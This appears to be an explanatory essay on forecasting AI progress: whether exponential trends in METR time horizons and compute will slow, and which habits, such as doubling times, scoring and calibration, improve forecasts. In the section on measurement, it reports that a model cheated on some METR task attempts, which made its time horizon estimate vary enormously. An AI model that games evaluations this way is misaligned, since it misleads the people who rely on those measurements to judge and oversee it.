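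## When is intuitive doubt about an exponential trend right?

Doubt about an exponential trend is always right eventually, because nothing can keep doubling forever. To help someone predict the next five years, though, it has to identify what will slow the growth and roughly when. Most people who expected AI progress to level off soon have been too early, though several limits could start to slow it before 2030.

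### The case against doubt

Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic who earlier worked on AlphaGo, argues against such doubt in "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again" (2025). He compares commentary on AI with the early weeks of Covid-19, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after it was obvious from the case numbers. He says some people see AI make programming mistakes and conclude that it will never program well, although AI that could program at all was science fiction a few years earlier. He says others see little difference between two successive models and decide that progress has stopped.

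Schrittwieser relies on METR's time horizons and on GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI's work with that of professionals in 44 occupations. He predicted that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.6 probably passed eight hours on METR's 50% measure in February, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

His argument is strong because everyday impressions are a poor way to detect this kind of progress. Someone who uses a chatbot only for tasks that would take a person ten minutes will see little difference between a model with a two-hour horizon and one with a 12-hour horizon. Dismissive impressions also have a bad record. Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026) recalls that when ChatGPT came out, dismissing language models was more the norm than the exception. *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*,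 a post attacking forecasts based on METR's trend, now has a 2026 note in which the writer says he seems to have been wrong.

But the pandemic is an awkward example for Schrittwieser because the doubling didn't last. People who ignored it in February 2020 were badly wrong, and so was anyone who assumed in late March that it would continue. Growth slowed within weeks, partly because people had taken the forecast seriously and stayed at home.

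### Why does an S-curve look exponential at first?

An S-curve grows by a nearly constant factor while it is far below its ceiling, then slows as it gets close. The usual formula is the logistic one. If a quantity starts at N0, has an initial doubling time of d and can never exceed a ceiling K, then

N(t) = K / (1 + (K/N0 − 1) · 2^(−t/d))

When t is small, the 1 in the denominator hardly matters, so the formula is almost the same as N0 · 2^(t/d). The table compares an exponential with two S-curves, all starting from 1.

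| Doubling times elapsed | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 39 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 72 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 98 |

After four doubling times, the lowest curve is only 13% below the exponential. An S-curve grows fastest, in absolute terms, at its inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, where its value is about half the exponential's. If measurements can be wrong by a factor of two, as they can for time horizons, the slowdown might not be visible until growth has passed its peak.

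The table also shows that raising the ceiling from 100 to 1,000 delays the inflection point by only 3.3 doublings, which is 13 months if the quantity doubles every four months. A doubter can therefore misjudge the limit by a factor of ten and still be nearly right about when growth will slow.

### Has the time horizon already passed its inflection point?

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that growth in AI capabilities might already have passed its inflection point. They fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. METR had reported that such a curve would put the inflection point far in the future, but the new fit put it on 6 June 2025.

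The two fits differ partly because the researchers measured error differently. METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold error counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizons themselves, which gives the newest models nearly all the influence. A 10% error on GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, counts about nine times as much as a tenfold error on GPT-3.5, whose horizon was about 30 seconds. By this measure, the S-curve had an error of 27 and METR's exponential 340. Ge and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't fair, since METR never meant its curve to minimise that error.

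They also offer a reason to expect a plateau. In a second model, a system's ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", the training that teaches it to work through a problem before answering. They prove that a product of staggered S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If three technologies each double a system's ability every year, together they multiply it by eight. The yearly factor drops to four when one technology levels off and to two when a second does. Growth stops when the last one levels off, unless someone has invented another. According to this second model, basic language models passed their inflection point in November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026.

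METR generally responds to such proposals by saying that the horizon's growth shows no sign of slowing. It adds that fitting an S-curve to only its left-hand side gives very different ceilings for small differences in the data. That is a good objection to the fitted date, but it also means that the data cannot rule out a ceiling.

Later models provide a better test. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point, and the best systems had horizons of nearly two hours at that point, in mid-2025, so the fitted ceiling must be roughly four hours. METR has since changed its tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon by about half and would raise the ceiling to around six hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours. The low end of its confidence interval, just over five hours, would still fit under the adjusted ceiling, but Claude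 Mythos Preview later reached 16 hours or more. The simple S-curve has therefore almost certainly failed.

The product model has not forecast well either. Its forecasts up to July 2026 nearly matched those from METR's seven-month doubling time, which would have taken GPT-5's horizon to only about four hours by February. Growth has sped up since 2024, but under the model it should slow as each technology matures. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update still found exponential growth on checkable tasks.

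*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, ranks the paper by Ge and colleagues first in a "hall of fame" of trends that people wrongly expected to flatten. This is a little harsh, because they said they were showing how fragile such forecasts are, not making one. They were right about that fragility, since two curves fitted the same 15 models well but implied completely different futures.

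### Would a slowdown show up in the measurements?

A slowdown could be hard to see, because time horizon estimates become less reliable as models improve. Until November 2026, METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and once a model solves most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

METR (2026) showed in March that a strictly better model can get a lower estimated horizon. If Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimate would have dropped from 12 hours to nine, because perfect scores on easy tasks make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% sooner. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would have cut the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did very well on five public machine-learning tasks.

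Errors in the human times add to the problem. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When measurements are this noisy, the tasks that appear longest are often ones whose lengths have been overestimated. Correcting for this might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

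Cheating can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended on how METR treated the attempts in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | more than 270 hours | – |

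METR considers none of these a robust measurement. The top and bottom rows differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months. With so much uncertainty about a single model, a plateau or an acceleration over a few months would be hard to establish.

A change in the slope could also come from the tasks instead of the models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and estimated how hard each task was for AI. Tasks that take a person between two and 30 minutes were about equally hard. A system could therefore need much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm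 of human time. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend, but they see no reason why much longer tasks must follow the same pattern.

Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen, and put Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. If horizons in every field doubled every four months, a 100-fold gap would mean a delay of a little over two years. Doubt about when AI will be able to do a particular job can therefore be right even if METR's trend is right for software.

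### Do exponential inputs give exponential results?

Exponential growth in compute can produce quite slow improvement in a model. Developers have found that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power of compute. Suppose the reducible error, the part that a better model could remove, is proportional to

compute^(−0.05)

OpenAI researchers published an exponent of about 0.05 in 2020. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Halving the error requires about a million times the compute, which would take more than eight years if compute grew 5x a year.

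A small fall in the error rate can still matter a great deal for long tasks. If one uncorrected mistake ruins a task, a system that fails on 1% of steps has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 0.5% it has the same chance of completing 138, and at 0.1%, nearly 700. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task it can complete at those odds. Ge and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, *The illusion of diminishing returns*, which found that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in task length.

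Prediction error and the rate of mistakes on a task are different measures, but if they fell together, 5x more compute a year would by itself lengthen the tasks models can complete by only about 8% a year. Most of the growth in METR's trend must therefore come from using compute in better ways, such as training models on practical tasks and teaching them to notice and fix their own mistakes.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that 46% of the growth in time horizons comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. On that estimate, if compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the doubling time would rise from 131 days to about 285, and the horizon would grow 2.4x a year instead of 7x. In practice, algorithms would probably improve more slowly, since researchers need compute to test their ideas.

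The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a straight line, but it tracks the same progress as METR's time horizon in different units. Naam reports that each five-point gain on the index has corresponded to roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own recent figure. A real slowdown should therefore show up in both measures.

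### What could slow the inputs?

The most obvious limit is money. The cost of the largest training runs has been rising 3.5x a year. At that rate, if the largest run costs $1 billion today, its counterpart in four years would cost $150 billion. In a little over eight years, a single run would cost more than the United States produces in a year, about $30 trillion. Spending growth must slow well before then, unless AI has made the economy much larger.

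Chips could become scarce earlier. If chip sales, measured in computing power, keep growing 2.5x a year and training compute keeps growing 5x, the share of the world's new AI chips needed for the largest run will roughly double each year. Starting from 2%, that share would reach 100% in less than six years.

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) considered power and chips together and concluded that a training run of about 2×10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 400 times Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the largest run grew 5x a year from mid-2025, it would reach that size in early 2029. Growth of 4x or 6x a year, the ends of Epoch AI's range, would shift the date by less than a year. If the feasibility estimate is right, the trend can continue for a few more years but probably not to the end of 2030.

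Developers may run short of text even sooner. In another 2024 paper, Epoch AI researchers estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Qwen3 used 36 trillion in 2025. If the largest datasets grow 2.6x a year from there, they will reach 300 trillion in mid-2027. But developers can also reuse text, generate new text with AI and train models on tasks that a computer can check. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* notes that researchers have kept finding ways around data shortages, and that nobody knows how long they can continue.

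In the most recent look inside a leading AI developer, METR staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026 with access to internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they saw no evidence that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next 12 months, but they had changed their minds several times and had little confidence in this conclusion. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. They thought AI's help with research explained about 80% of the speed-up.

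Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam also mentions an analysis by economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, progress depends more on the inputs that could run short.

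### Could slow adoption make the doubters right?

AI could keep improving exponentially on benchmarks while changing the economy slowly. At the end of 2025, people used it for only 5.7% of work tasks.

AI may perform much worse on real work than on benchmarks. Using figures from inside two AI developers, Naam calculates that in 2026 AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's benchmark predict task lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR bases its task lengths on people who are new to a project, and an expert might work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a gap of three or four times.

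A constant gap would only delay the effects of AI. Even a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap at OpenAI grew between June and October, which would mean that ability at real work doubles more slowly. Four months is a short period, so the claim needs more data, but doubters can check it.

### Exponentials that ended and exponentials that lasted

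History offers examples for both sides, and sometimes from the same industry.

| Trend | What happened | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Airspeed record | Stuck at about 3,500 km/h since 1976 | Engines reached their limits, and nobody had enough reason to pay for something faster |
| Clock speed of processors | Rose about 5,000-fold from 1971 to 2004, then less than doubled in 20 years | Faster chips became too hot |
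| Transistors per processor | Doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2024 | Engineers repeatedly found new ways to make and arrange them |
| Solar power | Grew much faster than official forecasts, year after year | Manufacturers kept cutting costs and adopting better cell designs |

In 1965, Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years. He then lengthened the doubling time to two years. Intel's first processor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell had 208 billion in 2024, which is 26 doublings in 53 years. Blackwell joins two large pieces of silicon because manufacturers could no longer make a single piece big enough. Designers also put more processing units on each chip when clock speeds stalled. Someone in 2004 could have correctly predicted that clock speeds would stop rising and still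 been wrong to conclude that computers would stop improving.

Parameter counts stopped growing steadily after 2020, yet AI models kept improving because developers used more data and then trained models to reason. But a new source of improvement doesn't always appear when an old one runs out. Jet engines kept airspeeds rising after propellers reached their limits, though nothing commercially worthwhile replaced the fastest jets.

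The solar forecasts made a different mistake. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* says that forecasters saw a large increase each year and assumed the next year would be flatter. (The essay attributes the forecasts to a "World Energy Organization", but they come from the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook*.) United Nations forecasters have made the same mistake with falling birth rates, repeatedly predicting that the decline was about to slow. Both trends had to flatten eventually, but the forecasters had no good reason to think it would happen when they predicted.

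### What makes doubt informed?

An informed doubter can say what will slow the growth, by when, and what would prove them wrong. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a post from early 2026, does this. It predicts that time horizons will return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success, accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. While that share was small, developers could increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute budget. Raising the share from 1% to 50% gives a 50-fold increase, which can't be repeated. There was no sign of the slowdown by November 2026, and if none appears by the end of 2027, the prediction will have failed.

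Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis gave a less useful reason for doubt in *The latest AI scaling graph*. They praised much of METR's work, but objected to a claim on social media that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest cognitive tasks that take over an hour. They said this failed even the "sniff test" of whether AI could circle the letter r in "strawberry". Naam's figures suggest that they were right to doubt the claim. But a simple mistake by today's models shows only that their abilities are uneven, and doesn't tell us how long the mistake will take to fix. Doubt based on the messiness of real work would have explained more and been easier to test.

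Someone who has no idea what might end a trend can still make a rough estimate from its age. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends assuming that a trend is as likely as not to last as long again as it already has. In the simplest version, if a trend has lasted T years, the chance that it will last at least x more is

T / (T + x)

AI's growth since 2019 has lasted about seven years, which gives it a 78% chance of lasting another two and a 50% chance of lasting another seven. But the faster growth in time horizons began only around 2024. If we count that as three years, the faster growth has a 60% chance of lasting two more years and a 30% chance of lasting seven more. A person with no special knowledge should therefore be fairly confident that AI will keep improving exponentially for a while, but much less confident that it will keep its current speed.

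## Which forecasting habits narrow the gap between expectation and outcome?

The habit with the strongest experimental support is to state growth as a doubling time and ask when a quantity will reach a given level. In an experiment about a spreading disease, people asked in this way typically answered correctly. People who were given a daily growth rate and asked to estimate the number of cases were typically too low by a factor of more than 60. Writing forecasts down, scoring them and practising on questions that are soon settled also help, though most of the evidence comes from subjects other than AI.

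### Ask when, not how much

Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, ran the experiment online on 25 and 26 March 2020, when Covid-19 had closed Switzerland's schools and most of its shops. The 459 participants were students at Swiss universities, none studying science, engineering or mathematics. They read about a country with 974 cases of a disease, growing 26% a day. At that rate, cases would double every three days and reach about a million in 30 days. Measures such as social distancing would slow the growth to 9% a day, so cases would double every eight days.

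Each student saw one of four versions, and the results given earlier came from only one. Students heard either growth rates or doubling times, and estimated either the number of cases after 30 days or how long the country would take to reach a million cases. All answered three questions, about fast growth, slow growth and the benefit of moving from fast to slow. They earned a flat fee of about $10 and agreed not to use a calculator. The table shows the median answers, with the share of students who underestimated the growth or the benefit in brackets.

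| What students heard and estimated | Fast growth | Slow growth | Benefit of slowing the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate, number of cases | 15,000 (90%) | 5,000 (65%) | 8,600 (94%) |
| Doubling time, number of cases | 256,000 (67%) | 15,000 (41%) | 82,000 (87%) |
| *Correct number of cases* | *1 million* | *13,000* | *985,000* |
| Growth rate, number of days | 30 (42%) | 90 (54%) | 60 (44%) |
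| Doubling time, number of days | 30 (21%) | 80 (28%) | 50 (36%) |
| *Correct number of days* | *30* | *80* | *50* |

The 21% in the fifth row are the students who thought reaching a million cases would take longer than 30 days. Other students guessed too short a time, so more than 21% were wrong, but the errors were no longer mostly in the same direction.

The difference in units explains only part of the improvement. Missing one doubling halves the estimated number of cases but shifts the estimated date by only three days. But growth from 974 to 15,000 cases in 30 days is about four doublings, and at that pace reaching a million would take 76 days. If the students who estimated dates had imagined growth that slow, their median would have been far above 30 days.

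A question about when a quantity will reach a given size already includes the large number, so people don't have to estimate it. If they also know the doubling time, they can find the date by counting doublings. Counting was unusually easy here because a million is almost exactly ten doublings from 974. Thirty days is also a natural round guess, which may have helped the students who heard only a growth rate.

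Knowing about the bias was not enough to prevent it. Among students who estimated cases, 83% of those who heard growth rates and 91% of those who heard doubling times thought most other participants had answered too low, yet most of them did so themselves. Among those who estimated dates, 66% expected the others to overestimate the time, but most of the others did not.

*Intuition and exponential growth*, a further analysis of the two groups that estimated cases, found that students who went straight to the question about slowing the spread gave much smaller answers than their own estimates of fast and slow growth implied. In the doubling-time group, a fitted line put their answers at 0.14 of the implied difference, compared with 0.81 for students who had already estimated both numbers. This suggests that someone comparing two growth rates should also work out both results before judging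 how far apart they are.

The same paper recommends the rule of 72, which divides 72 by the percentage growth rate to get the doubling time. The rule works well at 9% a day, but it is far off at the growth rates seen in AI. Growth of 5x a year is an increase of 400%, for which the rule gives a doubling time of about two months. The logarithm formula gives the correct figure, 5.2 months.

Asking for dates has not fixed AI forecasts either. LEAP's experts gave a date for the eight-hour time horizon that was still later than linear growth would suggest. They may have expected progress to slow. Asking for a date helps forecasters account for compounding, but they still have to choose a growth rate.

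### Put the trend on a logarithmic scale, and label it well

On a logarithmic chart, any slowdown in exponential growth bends the line. But many people misjudge how large the growth is on such a chart, as in the Vilnius experiment. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US residents the country's Covid-19 deaths up to 18 April 2020, half of the residents on a linear scale and half on a logarithmic one. They asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. According to their summary, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19* (2020), 84% answered correctly with the linear scale and 41% with the logarithmic one. Both groups were about equally confident.

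Participants also predicted the total for 25 April, and both groups overestimated it. The total rose from 39,014 to 54,256, but the average prediction was 63,429 with the linear scale and 71,250 with the logarithmic one. Romano and colleagues suggest that the higher number at the top of the logarithmic axis raised that group's predictions.

One reader of the summary objected that the questions covered changes over about a week, which a linear chart shows well, and suggested that a logarithmic chart might work better for a forecast four weeks ahead. The researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out. The Vilnius students picked the right growth path on a logarithmic scale, which supports the reader's suggestion.

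The evidence that the scale changes people's opinions is weaker. Romano and colleagues report effects on support for closing businesses and wearing masks, but only after adjusting for other answers, including how well people understood the graph. The scale affected that understanding, so the adjustment could have created the differences. *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, a survey experiment with 2,500 Canadians in April 2020, found no effect on support for confinement.

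Scientists misread logarithmic charts too. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) found in *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation* that 22% of papers in the journal *Ecology* in 2015 used a logarithmic scale at least once. They then tested how well ecologists understood such graphs. Their article *Eschew logarithmic obfuscation* reports that mistakes were about equally common at every age and career stage. A journal rejected an earlier version of their paper partly because a referee had misread its logarithmic axes.

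Better labels and a short explanation may prevent much of the misreading of logarithmic graphs. Melnik-Leroy and colleagues gave students two slides explaining that each main step on the axis was ten times the last, then showed them the graph again with more gridlines and numbers. The share who read the halfway point correctly rose from 35% to 89% among computer science students and from 50% to 58% among language students. The students were answering the same questions a second time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the explanation, the labels or the repetition.

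On a chart of time horizons, a forecaster could label the next points on the line 16 hours, 32 hours and 64 hours. The line stays straight, and the labels show what each step means.

### Write down a number and score it

Writing down a forecast prevents people from later deciding that they had expected the result. Danny Hernandez, who co-wrote OpenAI's "AI and Compute", makes this point in *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). The forecast should include a date and a source for judging the result, with a probability for an event or a median and range for a quantity.

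The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. For a yes-or-no question it is

(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and anyone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

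Forecasters get their best expected result under this score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose someone thinks an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, it worsens to 0.30, and if they hedge and say 50%, it worsens to 0.25.

The AI questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament show how badly confident mistakes can hurt a forecaster's score. If we treat the four AI results as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' probabilities score 0.82 on average and the experts' score 0.58, where lower is better. Both are much worse than saying 50% every time. But there were only four questions, and the results surprised nearly everyone.

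The Brier score doesn't show whether a forecaster tends to guess too high or too low. A 10% forecast for an event that happens and a 90% forecast for one that doesn't both score 0.81. Recording whether each outcome was above or below the median forecast helps reveal such a bias. Without bias, about half the outcomes should fall on each side, and the chance of at least nine out of ten independent outcomes landing above the median is about 1%. In the survey of forecasts for 2025, five of the seven quantities listed earlier came out above the median and two below. At least five of seven would land above it by luck almost a quarter of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general tendency to guess too low. AI results are also rarely independent, because a single new model can raise several scores at once.

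Forecasters also need to check whether their ranges are the right width. If they are, ten 90% ranges should produce about one miss, and the chance of three or more is only 7%.

Errors in forecasting exponential growth are often clearer when measured in time. The survey's median forecast of AI companies' revenue at the end of 2025 was $16 billion. If revenue grew at a constant percentage rate from $6.4 billion at the start of the year to $30.4 billion at the end, it passed $16 billion in early August, about five months earlier than forecast.

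### Practise on questions with quick answers

AI forecasts can take years to settle, so they are hard to learn from. Calibration training speeds up learning by asking people for probabilities or ranges on facts that someone can check immediately. Hernandez tried it at Twitch, a video-streaming company with perhaps a thousand employees. He built a quiz from the most important numbers in the company's history, and about a hundred people took it in one day. He told Koehler and colleagues that 97% of participants would recommend it to a coworker.

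The quiz's popularity doesn't show that it made anyone more accurate. Hernandez says two or three hours of such practice is enough to calibrate most people, so that things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time, but he gives no scores from before and after. He later helped the grant-maker Open Philanthropy with calibration training and grant forecasts, then moved on to measuring AI progress. His examples of training come from business rather than AI. He notes that most calibration studies use trivia, and he would like researchers to test whether someone who is calibrated on several subjects will be calibrated on a new one.

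People could easily make a quiz on AI, giving 80% ranges for the number of parameters in DeepSeek-V3, the cost of a training run or last year's best score on a benchmark, then looking up the answers. In an hour, they might discover overconfidence that would take two years to show up in their real forecasts.

Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a person who gave every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which events were more likely.

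The best evidence that training improves forecasting comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It competed in forecasting tournaments that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for questions about world politics and economics, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to training in probability and common errors. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that the trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the untrained ones in each of the four years. This gain is modest, but worthwhile for training that took less than an hour.

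The project also produced the main evidence for updating often in small steps. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2020) studied more than 400,000 of its forecasts on almost 500 questions and found that the most accurate people made frequent, small changes. Less accurate people tended to repeat their first answer or make rare, large changes. Copying the pattern may not bring the same accuracy, because some of it must reflect skill: a person whose first forecast is good won't need to change it much.

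For AI forecasts, updating often is safer advice than updating in small steps. Political questions often change gradually, but AI results can jump, as Minerva's did on MATH. After that jump, Metaculus forecasters moved their Olympiad forecast in the right direction, but not nearly far enough. Repeated small updates in the same direction are also a warning sign under the rule on expected changes of mind.

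### Decide in advance what would change your mind

Hernandez recommends deciding in advance what evidence would prompt you to act. His example is Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher who had decided to start working on AI policy once a program beat humans at Go. People who expect fast progress can also describe what the next five years would look like if progress were slow, and vice versa.

Koehler objected that a trigger may turn out to be badly chosen. Someone might see a program win at Go and realise this was less impressive than they had thought. Hernandez accepts this and treats such commitments as 80% or 90% binding. A person who abandons one at least knows they once considered the event important.

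He also suggests asking how likely something would have to be before it affected a decision. Someone who would change careers for a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years doesn't need to settle whether the chance is 30% or 50%.

This habit makes sense, but the support for it is mostly argument and example. The conditional trees described earlier apply it formally to AI, and their first questions will not be resolved until 2030. The most useful observations are those that are likely under one view and unlikely under its rival.

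### Have these habits worked on AI questions?

Scoring forecasts is the only one of these habits with much of a record on AI. It has exposed mistakes well, and there are some signs that people learn from it. After the surprises of 2022, Steinhardt's next forecasts were good on both MATH and MMLU, while Hypermind's were good only on MATH. But one person's forecasts on two benchmarks are too little evidence to conclude that scoring caused the improvement.

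The evidence on doubling times and logarithmic charts comes from epidemics, and the evidence on training and frequent updating comes from geopolitics. The arithmetic of doubling is the same for any subject, so the first two habits should carry over to AI fairly well. General forecasting skill carries over less reliably, as the superforecasters' results on AI showed.

Hernandez said in Clearer Thinking's *How quickly is AI advancing?* (2023) that models since GPT-3 had been close to what he expected. To forecast, he converts growth into jumps that people have already seen. He estimates that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a 300- to 600-fold increase in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), and asks how soon the next step of that size will come. He finds this more reliable than predicting scores on particular benchmarks, which are much noisier.

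But he said this afterwards and did not point to written forecasts, so it is weak evidence for his method. In the same interview he estimated that growth in spending on the largest models had slowed from about 8x a year to between 2x and 4x. He had helped measure the original compute trend, and he had to revise its growth rate within five years.

### One question from start to finish

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when a developer will train a model with 10^28 FLOP. Grok 4, released in mid-2025, used about 5×10^26, so the threshold is 20 times higher. At a yearly growth factor of g, the time in years is

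log(20) / log(g)

The forecaster assigns invented probabilities to three growth rates and to a fourth case for anything slower. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so each growth rate also implies how fast spending must rise.

| Growth in compute | Growth in spending | Years from mid-2025 | Reaches 10^28 | Largest run in mid-2028 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
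| 5x a year | about 3.4x | 1.9 | spring 2027 | 6×10^28 | 40% |
| 3x a year | 2x | 2.7 | spring 2028 | 1.4×10^28 | 30% |
| 2x a year | 1.3x | 4.3 | autumn 2029 | 4×10^27 | 20% |
| Slower | under 1.3x | more than 4.3 | later | under 4×10^27 | 10% |

The fastest rate gets more weight than any other because it matches the trend since 2020. The slower rates together get 60% because spending can't keep more than tripling for long. Hernandez suggests handling disagreement among experts the same way, by giving each view some weight instead of choosing one.

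The starting date matters as much as the growth rate. Someone who made this forecast in late 2026 and counted from then, instead of from Grok 4's release, would put every date more than a year too late, unless growth had stopped in between.

Adding up the rows gives a 40% chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2027, 70% by the end of 2028 and 90% by the end of 2029. Averaging the growth rates instead would be a mistake, because the weighted average of the first three, about 3.7x a year, reaches 10^28 in autumn 2027, and the forecaster gives only a 40% chance of reaching it by then.

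The forecaster writes down 70% for the end of 2028. Developers often don't publish compute figures, so the question also needs a source to settle it, such as Epoch AI's estimates a year after the deadline. A run that outsiders never estimate would then count as a no, which is a reason to forecast slightly less than 70%.

Next, the forecaster decides what would change the forecast, which is whether any public estimate exceeds 5×10^27 FLOP by mid-2027, and writes down how likely that is under each of the three rates. By then, the runs predicted from the fastest and slowest rates differ by a factor of six. Estimates from mid-2026 would help little, because the predicted runs are 2.5×10^27, 1.5×10^27 and 1×10^27 FLOP, and compute estimates can be wrong by a factor of 2.5.

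| Growth in compute | Probability now | Chance of such an estimate | Probability if it appears | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year | 40% | 80% | 69% | 15% |
| 3x a year | 30% | 40% | 26% | 34% |
| 2x a year | 20% | 10% | 4% | 34% |
| Slower | 10% | 5% | 1% | 18% |
| **10^28 by the end of 2028** | **70%** | | **95%** | **49%** |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third in each row, divided by the sum of those products, 46.5%. The last column is calculated the same way, using the chance that no such estimate appears. The forecast will either rise to 95% or fall to 49%, and the average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is still 70%. If news about spending showed the leading developers' training budgets rising by a third a year, the forecaster should also move weight towards 2x, well before mid-2027.

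The original forecast scores 0.09 if the run happens in time and 0.49 if it doesn't. One score is weak evidence of the forecaster's skill, but the table also shows which growth rate they believed in and why, so they can see what to correct.
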